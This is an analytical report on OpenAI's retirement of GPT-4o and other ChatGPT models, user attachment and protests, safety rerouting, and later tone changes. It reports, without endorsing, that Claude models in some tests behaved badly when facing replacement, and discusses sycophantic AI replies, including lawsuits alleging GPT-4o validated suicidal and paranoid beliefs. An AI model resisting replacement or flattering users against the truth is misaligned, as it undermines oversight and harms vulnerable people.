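*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes a November 2024 survey of 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among the heaviest users. Both heavy and ordinary users seemed sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. OpenAI therefore had some warning nine months before it removed GPT-4o. However, the respondents were not typical customers, since they all used voice mode and had chosen to answer a pop-up on the website.

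The researchers also used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional signs, such as affection for the chatbot or requests for support. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Most of these users showed any given sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

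The third part was the MIT Media Lab's trial, which 981 people completed. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Fang (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports that people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how much extra time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Duchesne and Xu add that nobody measured participants' well-being before they first used AI, and that a crisis can increase both distress and use.

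The trial tested warmth more directly by comparing two voices, an engaging one that expressed more emotion and a neutral one. Phang and colleagues found no significant evidence that people behaved differently towards the engaging voice or had more emotional conversations with it. Four weeks with an account that researchers set up may be too short to form the sort of bond that the Keep4o protesters described.

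The most direct estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages in a given week showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15% is around 1.2 million people.

That number is very uncertain. As OpenAI points out, even an accurate test for something rare will flag many people who do not have it. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users, it would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, two-thirds of the total. It could also miss people who rarely put their feelings into words. OpenAI was looking for emotional reliance, its term for an unhealthy dependence, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of other relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who is fond of a model and would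 be sad to lose it, but sees friends regularly, should not count.

The figures from the protests measure something else entirely:

| | Who or what was counted | Sign of attachment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naito** | Japanese posts about GPT-4o | Model described as a friend or partner | 78% |
| **Naito** | English posts about GPT-4o | Model described as a friend or partner | 38% |
| **Lai** | English posts with the hashtag | Relational attachment | 27% |
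| **Wu** | Posts with the hashtag that gave a reason | Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| **OpenAI** | All weekly users of ChatGPT | Possible emotional reliance | 0.15% |

The first four rows describe people who cared enough to write in public. Even if all 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection belonged to people with heightened attachment, they would be only about one in 190 of the people with heightened attachment that OpenAI's estimate implies for a single week. The rest may have felt differently about the change or not minded it. Researchers can use hashtag samples to learn what reasons people give and which reasons go together, but not to estimate how many customers a company would upset by changing a model.

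OpenAI's figure has the opposite weakness, since it covers everyone but does not show which model people were attached to, or why. Campaigners fairly object to another OpenAI statistic, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o by January 2026, because most of the users counted were on the free plan and could not choose it. The share among subscribers must have been higher, and even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users can be several hundred thousand people.

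### What the protesters were attached to

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it wrote that it had brought the model back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move uses such as "creative ideation", and because they preferred its conversational style. The posts suggest that work mattered less than this implies, and that companionship and choice mattered more.

The best-supported explanation is that protesters valued GPT-4o's manner, but few treated it as just a matter of style. In Wu's collection, only 11% of the posts that praised the model's way of interacting gave no other reason, while 42% also mentioned trust or a relationship.

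Shared history seems to have mattered less by itself. Only 11% of the posts that gave reasons cited it or the personalised support that came with it, and nearly two-thirds of those also mentioned the relationship. People kept their old conversations but could still feel that somebody else was answering, much as Replika's users had.

Some users had given this personality a name. One mourned "Hugh", an "emotional support cryptid" they had not been able to say goodbye to. Neither Lai nor Wu counted such personas separately, so their studies don't show how common they were. Like some of the Soulmate users Banks studied, these people saw the companion as inseparable from its platform. Lai thinks this helps explain why few of them wrote about moving elsewhere.

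People who depended on the model for work or as an accessibility aid had a more practical reason to want it unchanged. They account for a small share of the posts but a large share of the responses to the campaign's survey, which the organisers advertised as a study of accessibility.

The right to choose had broad support and was the main reason most often given on its own. Still, people rarely campaign for the right to choose something they do not care about. One user in Lai's study who demanded a choice already thought of the model as a person, writing, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

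The studies don't establish how much of the attachment was to flattery. Lai groups validation with respect and being understood under personal relevance, and Wu's category for interaction style includes empathy and a grasp of context. Neither researcher checked whether GPT-4o's answers were true. Few people would write that they missed having a chatbot agree with their mistakes, so researchers would need to read users' conversations with GPT-4o.

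## Rerouting, retirement and later withdrawals, September 2025 to December 2026

Subscribers who regained GPT-4o in August 2025 kept it for six months, but from September OpenAI sent some of their messages to other models. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and did not bring it back. Later that year it retired GPT-4.5 and set dates for retiring GPT-5.6 and a popular voice mode. Users objected to most of these decisions, including some that had little to do with flattery.

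### The rerouting dispute

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out the company's safety plans for the next 120 days. Under one of them, the router would send conversations in which ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The blogger Reece (2025), who quoted this passage, welcomed the change and regretted only that OpenAI had not made it earlier.

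OpenAI had a good safety reason for rerouting. People were turning to ChatGPT at very difficult moments, and the company had already admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or dependency. A person in crisis is also badly placed to compare models, and someone who had picked GPT-4o for its good stories had not really chosen it for crisis support.

By late September, subscribers had noticed that GPT-4o was no longer answering all the messages they sent it. In response, Turley wrote that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" that could switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the system chose a model for each message, so the user's selected model might answer the next one, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

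The Decoder pointed out that this was much broader than the "acute distress" of the original plan. A message about missing a dead parent is emotional but not an emergency. GPT-4o would have answered it under the plan of 2 September, but a different model might answer it under the system Turley described.

Users objected that OpenAI was switching models secretly and overriding adults' choices for their own good. One user, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, complained of "silent overrides", called the model menu "basically UI theater" and wrote that adults deserve to choose a model that fits their tolerance for risk. Users could not turn the system off, even if they were paying mainly for access to GPT-4o.

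OpenAI partly addressed the secrecy of rerouting by telling users about it. *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on its developer forum, reproduces the company's explanation of the "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under a rerouted reply. Even with the note, users learn of the switch only after the other model has answered.

The charge of paternalism is harder to settle. Rerouting mattered most to people who wanted GPT-4o for companionship. GPT-4o could still help them write a story, but GPT-5 might reply when they wrote about their own grief. OpenAI had returned GPT-4o in August and was now, in effect, withholding it from many of the conversations they had wanted it back for. If De Freitas and colleagues are right about what people mourn, switching models from message to message could also make a companion seem to disappear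 and return several times in an evening, though nobody has measured this.

But these were also the conversations where GPT-4o's faults could do the most harm, so a safeguard that exempted them would have achieved little. A participant in the forum thread told a dissatisfied user that they might be able to steer GPT-4o safely, but that many people could not. An opt-out for adults would have respected users who could, but those who couldn't might have been the quickest to use it. The broad trigger is the weakest part of OpenAI's case, because while acute distress can justify overriding someone's choice for a few messages, ordinary sadness is a much poorer reason.

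On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and began rerouting sensitive messages to it from all non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI said the updated model handled these messages as well as the slower thinking model did. It later reported that clinicians comparing responses to difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. This is the best evidence that rerouting helped people in real danger, but it is of little use for judging the effect on the much larger number who were only talking about their feelings. OpenAI did not say how many messages it rerouted.

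### Two weeks' notice

The first sign that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o came from the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that on 18 November 2025 the company told developers it would shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API version that tracked the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that relatively few developers still used it, and that OpenAI had announced no date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT itself.

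On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. The company said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had better personalities and more controls over tone, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that some people would find the loss frustrating. The announcement did not mention sycophancy, although GPT-4o had scored much worse than its successor on OpenAI's own sycophancy test.

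Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but subscribers, some of whom had built a routine or a relationship around GPT-4o, got 15 days. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for a generally available model and three months for a specialised variant, unless safety or the law requires a faster shutdown. Only preview models may be withdrawn with about as little notice as subscribers got, and OpenAI advises businesses not to rely on those for critical work.

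According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o for a few more weeks in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular task.

| Where people could use GPT-4o | Last day or shutdown date |
|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, individual subscribers** | 13 February 2026 |
| **API, "chatgpt-4o-latest"** | 17 February 2026 |
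| **Custom GPTs, business and education customers** | 3 April 2026 |
| **API, version of May 2024** | 23 October 2026 |
| **API, versions of August and November 2024** | 14 January 2027 |

The versions in the last two rows all date from 2024, so they are older than the one OpenAI restored after the April 2025 rollback, which was probably close to the one people campaigned for in August. Once "chatgpt-4o-latest" was gone, even users who could program could reach only an earlier version of the model they missed.

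OpenAI kept to its planned date this time, although campaigners petitioned it again and some users called for cancellations, as the title of TechRadar's *Time to cancel* indicates.

### How many people 0.1% is

The 0.1% figure could represent hundreds of thousands of people or more, depending on which users OpenAI counted. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) applied it to 800 million weekly users to get about 800,000 people, which combines a daily percentage with a weekly total. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, and there were 400 million of them, the figure would represent 400,000 people. With a total of one billion, it would represent a million.

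These are all single-day counts. Someone who talked to GPT-4o only at weekends would be counted on two days out of seven, so the number of people who used it at least once a month must have been higher.

The campaigners were also right that most of the people counted had no choice, since only paying subscribers could use the model selector, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*. To find the share among people who could choose GPT-4o, divide 0.1% by the share of users who pay:

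| Share of users who pay | Share of paying users who chose GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% |

This calculation does not depend on whether ChatGPT had 400 million users or a billion. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what share of users paid, but the Financial Times had put it at about 5% in October 2025, which would mean that one subscriber in 50 chose GPT-4o on a typical day. But subscribers probably visit more often than other users. If they made up 10% of each day's visitors, the figure would be one in 100.

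Among people who could choose GPT-4o, the share using it was therefore probably 10 to 40 times the published figure, but still small. That share may also understate how many subscribers preferred GPT-4o, because GPT-5.2 was the default and they had to select GPT-4o themselves. A blind comparison would have measured preference more fairly than usage did.

If the same 800,000 people each paid $20 a month, they brought in roughly $16 million a month, or $192 million a year. OpenAI would have lost that much only if all of them had cancelled over GPT-4o's retirement. If one in ten had, the loss would have been about $19 million a year, minus what the company saved by no longer running the model. OpenAI has not published the number of cancellations.

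### Lawsuits over validating replies

While campaigners were asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, several families were suing the company over what the model had written. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first lawsuit in San Francisco that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help many times.

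In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more suits in California. Four concerned suicides, and three concerned people who said that ChatGPT had reinforced their delusions or otherwise harmed their mental health. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic. A month later, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself, filed another suit, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him.

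Sycophancy is central to these cases because the plaintiffs object mainly to what ChatGPT agreed with. A cold reply that confirmed a paranoid belief could have been as dangerous as a friendly one. Chat records can show that the model endorsed such a belief, but it is hard to tell from them what the person would have done without that endorsement, especially if the illness began before the conversations. No court had decided that question when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so the complaints remained allegations.

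The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to resist the protesters even while they were pending. Each additional month of offering GPT-4o would have led to more conversations that could end in a claim, and the company would have had to explain why it continued to sell a model after families had blamed it for deaths. OpenAI has not said whether this affected its decision.

### Why protest worked in August and failed in February

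Nobody at OpenAI has publicly compared the two decisions, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most obvious difference is that the August protesters had many separate complaints, including the broken router and the missing menu, and OpenAI had dealt with most of these complaints by January. Those who still objected were a much smaller group, mainly people who wanted GPT-4o itself.

OpenAI also had better information than in August, when it could see angry posts but had no record of how many subscribers would pick GPT-4o if they also had GPT-5. Altman had said then that the company would watch usage before deciding how long to keep the old model. Six months later, OpenAI used its usage figure to justify retiring GPT-4o.

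Cost may have played some part. VentureBeat's comparison of API prices shows that in November 2025 OpenAI charged developers $2.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of text sent to GPT-4o, and half as much for GPT-5.1. It charged the same for text written by either model. But prices are only a rough guide to costs, and Turley had said that cost was not the reason for the August removal.

The usage explanation has the most support, because OpenAI gave it and later used it again for Standard voice. But usage depends partly on what the company does. OpenAI made newer models the default, listed GPT-4o as a legacy model and had other models answer some of the messages sent to it. Each of these steps gives users a reason to stop using it. Low usage after six months shows that most people accept the replacement, but not that they prefer it.

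The August concession therefore looks more like a delay than a reversal. It still gave subscribers six months to finish projects, try other models and save what they wanted to keep, although many may not have known they needed to.

### Standard voice

A dispute over ChatGPT's spoken replies followed a similar course, though flattery played a much smaller part. In Standard voice, software turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a second program reads it aloud. This is slow, but the user hears what a text model has written. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace Standard voice after 30 days with Advanced voice, which responds faster and lets the user interrupt.

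Users disliked Advanced for different reasons. In the forum post *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, a user complained that it was "unhelpfully stylized" and less accurate, and asked for a "Plain Mode" with no added style. In another thread, *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, a user called Standard "warm, steady, and unhurried" and said it had made them braver and kinder. A third user, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*, compared Advanced to a melodramatic stage actor and said that the more it imitated a human, the more they noticed it was artificial.

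Some of these people missed warmth, and others wanted less of it, or at least a less performative voice. None of them complained that the new voice contradicted them more often. On 9 September 2025, the day Standard was due to end, OpenAI announced that it would stay while the company worked on Advanced, because it was "special to many".

The reprieve lasted 15 months. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Standard and Advanced would end on 11 December, leaving GPT-Live, a model introduced in July that can listen and speak at the same time. Advanced will remain available for a while in live video and screen sharing. OpenAI said that voice use had nearly doubled since GPT-Live's release and that nearly everyone who talked to ChatGPT now used GPT-Live (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*). The announcement, which also appears in OpenAI's Ukrainian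 release notes, *Примітки до релізу*, adds that the company is still working on the depth of GPT-Live's answers and on keeping context between conversations.

SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026) found complaints that GPT-Live could not read earlier messages and remembered little. People who used voice for work wanted fuller answers. Others had personal reasons for wanting to keep Standard voice. One petition signer wrote that Cove, one of the Standard voices, sounded like his late brother, and that removing it would be like "losing him again". Cove also exists in GPT-Live but sounds slightly different there, which could be enough for him to lose the resemblance.

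Several petitions have gathered thousands of signatures in total. One of them, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, comes from the founder of a Reddit community with more than 1,100 members. It advises supporters to write about work, accessibility and subscriptions, and not to focus on ChatGPT as a romantic partner or only companion, claim that they cannot cope without a voice, or threaten self-harm. The petition explains that such messages would turn a product decision into a safety debate, because OpenAI is concerned about unhealthy emotional reliance.

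This is a change from August 2025, when people publicly told Altman that they had lost a friend and got the model back within days. The organisers now expect such messages to count against them. Their advice may well be sensible, but it makes petitions less useful as evidence of how signatories feel. A researcher who counted the reasons given under this one would find many about accessibility and few about love.

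By 7 December, four days before the deadline, OpenAI had not reversed its decision or answered SEXTECHGUIDE's question about whether it might. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* described the protesters as a small but very vocal group. OpenAI has not said how many people still use Standard voice, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation they could make for GPT-4o from the 0.1% figure.

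### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.6

The retirement of GPT-4.5 drew less protest. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice on 28 May 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 27 June, citing limited usage. By then only paying users could access it, and only through their settings. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* noted that it was the last GPT-4 model still available in ChatGPT.

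GPT-4.5 had devoted users, including some of the people who protested in August 2025. But neither OpenAI's notice nor Android Authority's report mentions flattery, and no study has examined how users reacted to this retirement. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave o3, which people valued for logic, 90 days' notice, three times as long as GPT-4.5 got.

On 23 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it aims to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, with exceptions for some other products and customers, according to a copy of the company's notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Sol will then have been in ChatGPT for less than six months. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported the next day that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, and that one called the news "painful".

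OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as a model for complex work such as coding and research. The complaint Blake reports is about quality, though some users may also have liked the model's manner. People mourned a recent model that OpenAI had promoted for its competence, so a protest over losing a model is poor evidence that the model was flattering.

This weakens an argument made in November 2025 by roon, the OpenAI employee who had received the appeals for GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat, he called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would soon die, though he later apologised for the wording. He saw the campaign to save the model as part of the problem, because GPT-4o had learned to please people so well that they fought its retirement, which made it look as if the model were defending itself through its users.

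The mechanism is plausible, and training on user approval could produce it unintentionally. But users also campaigned for a voice mode that some of them valued for being plain. Users' loyalty alone doesn't show whether a model manipulates people or serves them well. Tests of what GPT-4o wrote are stronger evidence against it.

### How Anthropic retires its models

Anthropic had seen the same kind of attachment by August 2025, when users held the mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet. That November, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it. Anthropic records any preferences the model expresses about future models but does not promise to act on them.

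Users' attachment to old models was only one of the reasons Anthropic gave for retiring them more gently. Researchers may want to study old models, and Anthropic thinks that models might have interests of their own. The company was also concerned about safety, because in some tests Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. It hoped that gentler retirement would make such behavior less likely.

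Storing a model's weights doesn't immediately help someone who misses it, but it keeps the retirement reversible. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o's retirement contains no promise to preserve its weights. Anthropic still continued to retire most of its old models, explaining that the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which some users and researchers admired for its distinctive character. It formally retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and to developers who asked for access. It also began publishing essays by the model in a newsletter. The company described these steps as an experiment and did not promise to do the same for later models.

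Anthropic's policy for Opus 3 is clearly better for attached users than two weeks' notice, and it resembles what the Keep4o campaigners had asked for. It was also an easier decision than OpenAI's, because Opus 3's admirers were not mainly defending its readiness to agree with them and Anthropic had far fewer consumers to serve. Under the same policy, OpenAI would have kept offering GPT-4o, which had nearly three times its successor's sycophancy score, probably to many of the people most vulnerable to sycophancy. Preserving GPT-4o's weights without offering access would avoid that risk, but the campaigners still could not talk to the model.

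## How OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's tone after GPT-5

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it argued that its newer models had better personalities and gave users more control over tone. It had been working on both since the protests. In November 2025 it made ChatGPT's default model warmer, and by August 2026 it had adjusted the tone at least six more times, not always in the same direction. It is harder to tell whether flattery returned with the warmth, because OpenAI's later safety tests concentrated on emotional reliance rather than flattery.

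### The October 2025 memo

In October 2025 Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent OpenAI's staff an urgent message, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation. He wrote that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

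The choice of target matters because HH, the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April, had also brought users back more often. A company that chooses between candidate models by how many users return each day could easily choose another flattering one accidentally, unless it can reject a model for failing a sycophancy test of the kind OpenAI had promised.

A chatbot can also fail to connect with people because it is curt or too cautious, so the memo is not evidence that OpenAI decided to bring flattery back. The same month, on 27 October, the company tightened its rules on attachment by adding a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec. OpenAI says the section discourages behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. It applies even when a user sees the assistant as a companion.

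### What "warmer by default" meant

Sixteen days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. It described the fast version, GPT-5.1 Instant, as "warmer by default and more conversational", and also gave the slower thinking version a warmer, more empathetic tone. The company said it had "heard clearly from users" that AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart.

The announcement compares old and new replies, including a pair in which a user feels stressed and asks for relaxation tips. GPT-5 begins with a list of "simple, effective ways" to ease stress. GPT-5.1 Instant begins with "I've got you, Ron" and a reassurance that stress is normal with everything he has going on lately. Both give much the same advice, including breathing exercises, a few minutes outdoors and a warm shower. Nearly all the added warmth is in the greeting, and it makes the reply no less honest if Ron really has had a lot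 going on.

The other pair is less reassuring. A user who spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replies that most people probably didn't, and mentions the "spotlight effect", our tendency to overestimate how much others notice our mishaps. GPT-5.1 Thinking replies, "no, they didn't". It adds that such moments make people more likable, that the others "probably respected that you powered through", and that most people would have crumbled a bit.

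This reply is warmer than GPT-5's but also more sycophantic. The model had no evidence of what anyone at the meeting thought, and the user had not described any feat of endurance. OpenAI's Model Spec rejects a reply that assures a man his girlfriend will forgive him, because the assistant has no evidence that she will. The coffee reply has the same fault, though much less depends on it. GPT-5 also flattered the user a little by calling them "competent, not clumsy", but it hedged its answer and gave a general reason for it.

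OpenAI picked these examples to advertise the new tone, so they are better evidence of what the company was aiming for than of how the model usually behaved. They still show how easily warmth and flattery can occur together. The reply OpenAI presented as more comforting was comforting partly because it overstated how much information the model had.

### Six more changes in nine months

OpenAI's release notes record most of what happened next. The description of the last change in the table comes from DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*.

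| Date in 2026 | Model | Change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| **22 January** | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone to the context |
| **10 February** | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| **3 March** | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| **16 March** | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of replies |
| **28 May** | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
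| **6 August** | GPT-5.6 Sol | More direct, readier to correct the user |

The first two changes came 19 days apart and seem to shift the tone in opposite directions. They may be compatible, since OpenAI wrote both times that it wanted the tone to suit the conversation, and a model that chats casually about dinner can still be serious when discussing a diagnosis. The January change was only a new system prompt, but the February update also applied to the API, so OpenAI had probably changed the model itself.

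In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more measured three days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, when the people about to lose GPT-4o were asking for the opposite. The company would presumably have waited if winning them over had been its main goal.

OpenAI wrote that the 3 March changes directly reflected user feedback, and that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". This is true, but it also means the company was adjusting the model partly according to what users said they liked, as it had before April 2025. Whether fewer caveats are an improvement depends on which ones disappear. The user who failed the driving test loses little if the assistant stops saying it isn't a driving instructor, but it should still say that it hasn't seen the marking sheet, because otherwise the user may mistake a guess for a diagnosis. Dropping "overly declarative" phrases,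 by contrast, should make the model sound less sure of itself.

In January, OpenAI also shortened the thinking time on two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that people preferred faster responses. Users notice a delay immediately but may never notice that a quicker answer was slightly worse. Their approval of flattering answers can mislead developers in the same way, since they may like the flattery without noticing that the answer is worse.

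The 16 March update removed the teasers that GPT-5.3 Instant had been putting at the end of replies, such as "You'll never believe…" or "I can tell you these three things that…". In the driving-test example, the model would have explained the marking sheet and then offered to reveal the one fault that examiners never forgive. The teasers probably did keep people talking, so a company interested only in longer conversations would have had a reason to leave them in. OpenAI did not explain how the model came to use them.

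Only the August change dealt with sycophancy directly. DataNorth reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now "pushes back with a correction" where agreeing would not be useful. Plus and Pro subscribers also began to get both quick answers and carefully reasoned ones from the same model. Until then, asking for more thought had meant switching to a model with a different tone and style. The change should help users who feel that somebody else has started answering, a complaint that has recurred in the protests since Replika.

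OpenAI made one large move toward warmth, in November 2025. After that it mostly removed irritating habits, and by the following August it was advertising a model that disagreed more. Taken together, the updates do not look like a steady return to GPT-4o. However, release notes describe only what OpenAI intended, and those for the April 2025 update gave no hint of the flattery that followed.

### Letting users set the tone

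OpenAI's other response was to let users choose. With GPT-5.1 it expanded the personality presets to eight, counting the default:

| Preset | How OpenAI described it in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Default** | Balanced |
| **Professional** | Polished and precise |
| **Friendly** (formerly Listener) | Warm and chatty |
| **Candid** | Direct and encouraging |
| **Quirky** | Playful and imaginative |
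| **Efficient** (formerly Robot) | Concise and plain |
| **Nerdy** | Exploratory and enthusiastic |
| **Cynical** | No description |

OpenAI also began testing separate controls for how warm, concise and easy to scan ChatGPT's replies are, and for its use of emojis. Changes to these settings apply immediately to all chats, including ongoing ones.

Simo argued against a single default, citing OpenAI's user research, which found that some people want blunt, neutral answers and others want empathy. She added that most people want both at different times, such as empathy about their health and directness about copywriting, and that they want them from one assistant rather than several characters. She thought eight personalities were too few to cover human variety, but that many people prefer a short menu to a blank text box. More demanding users could write their own instructions, which GPT-5.1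 would follow more reliably.

This is a good argument about tone. Offering a choice of tones also takes some pressure off the default, a benefit Simo did not mention. Users who can select Friendly have less reason to complain. If OpenAI offered only one tone, everyone who missed GPT-4o would have a reason to campaign for a warmer ChatGPT for all users, including those who never wanted one.

An obvious objection to letting users choose a preset is that the users who most want validation will choose the most validating one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users badly want approval, and that 60 of them choose Friendly, along with 180 of the other 900. People who badly want approval would then be 10% of all users but 25% of those on Friendly. Any fault in that preset would disproportionately affect the people least likely to report it, because they would enjoy it.

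How much this matters depends on whether Friendly agrees with people more often. If it only adds sympathy, the concentration is harmless and users get what they wanted. OpenAI's sample replies suggest that Friendly doesn't agree more often, but a few samples are weak evidence, and the Nerdy preset's goblins showed that training for one personality can have unintended effects. OpenAI could settle this by giving the model the same false claims under every preset and counting how often it agreed.

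Simo accepted part of the objection. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would clearly be a bad idea. She argued that the best people in our lives also challenge us, and that AI should do the same. She said a central question at OpenAI was where to draw the line between what people want from AI in the moment and what they want from it over time, but she did not say where the line should be.

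When a user asks ChatGPT for a certain tone, it can offer to save the preference. This is useful for someone who keeps asking for shorter answers. But someone who asks it to be gentler after a bad day may accept the offer and then get gentler replies in every chat, including the one in which they show it a business plan. They can change the setting back at any time, but people often leave settings alone.

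Two readers who replied to Simo's newsletter post had different views on being challenged. One, who regards ChatGPT as something like a friend, hoped OpenAI would favour adult autonomy over paternalism and complained that the safety router had often got in the way. This reader warned that if careful companies refuse to meet the need for companionship, less scrupulous ones will. That is a serious argument for offering warmth but a much weaker one for offering flattery, because the same reasoning would justify copying whatever the worst competitor sells.

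The other reader wanted consistency from tools and pushback from humans, and found that a model's pushback can become paternalistic when there is work to do. This reader didn't want praise either. Someone who dislikes being lectured may still want to know that a figure in their spreadsheet is wrong, so a model can argue less about how people choose to work without becoming more sycophantic.

### What OpenAI measured after GPT-5

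OpenAI did not repeat GPT-5's sycophancy test on each later model, which makes it harder to check whether flattery returned. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety card for the August update, contains no sycophancy test, even though the update was supposed to make the model disagree more readily. The safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do not list one either. They cover some kinds of dishonesty, such as deceiving users about coding work, but a model that reports its own work truthfully can still tell a user that a foolish plan is brilliant.

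Accuracy tests do not show whether a model is sycophantic. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult questions, one of which came from conversations where users had flagged mistakes. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT became less accurate as it became more pleasant. But a model that does well on these tests may still agree with a false claim when the truth is unwelcome. For example, it may say that driving examiners have no quota when asked directly, but agree that they do when the user is crying about a failed test.

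OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance in October 2025. An AI grader checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. In the first results, which covered difficult conversations of this kind, OpenAI judged 50% of the August model's responses acceptable, compared with 97% for the model it released on 3 October.

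A good score on this test does not rule out sycophancy. Both flattering replies to the failed driver would pass, because agreeing that an imaginary quota exists does not encourage dependence on the chatbot. An honest model could still fail by telling a lonely user that it is always there for them and that they need nobody else.

By 2026 OpenAI was also using a harder version of the test, in which another program plays the user. That program responds to what the model writes and tries to get it to break the rules over a long exchange. The score is the share of the model's messages that follow the rules. In August 2026 OpenAI published the results below, with scores from a separate test for users under 18.

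| Model | Long simulated conversations | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.3 Instant** | 0.987 | not reported |
| **GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch** | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| **GPT-5.5 Instant, May update** | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| **GPT-5.5 Instant, June update** | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, August** | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna, August** | 0.965 | 0.927 |

These scores cannot be added to the earlier series that began with 50% and 97% because the test conversations are different. OpenAI also warns that its graders and policies change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. It built the tests from difficult cases, so the scores do not measure how often a problem occurs in ordinary use.

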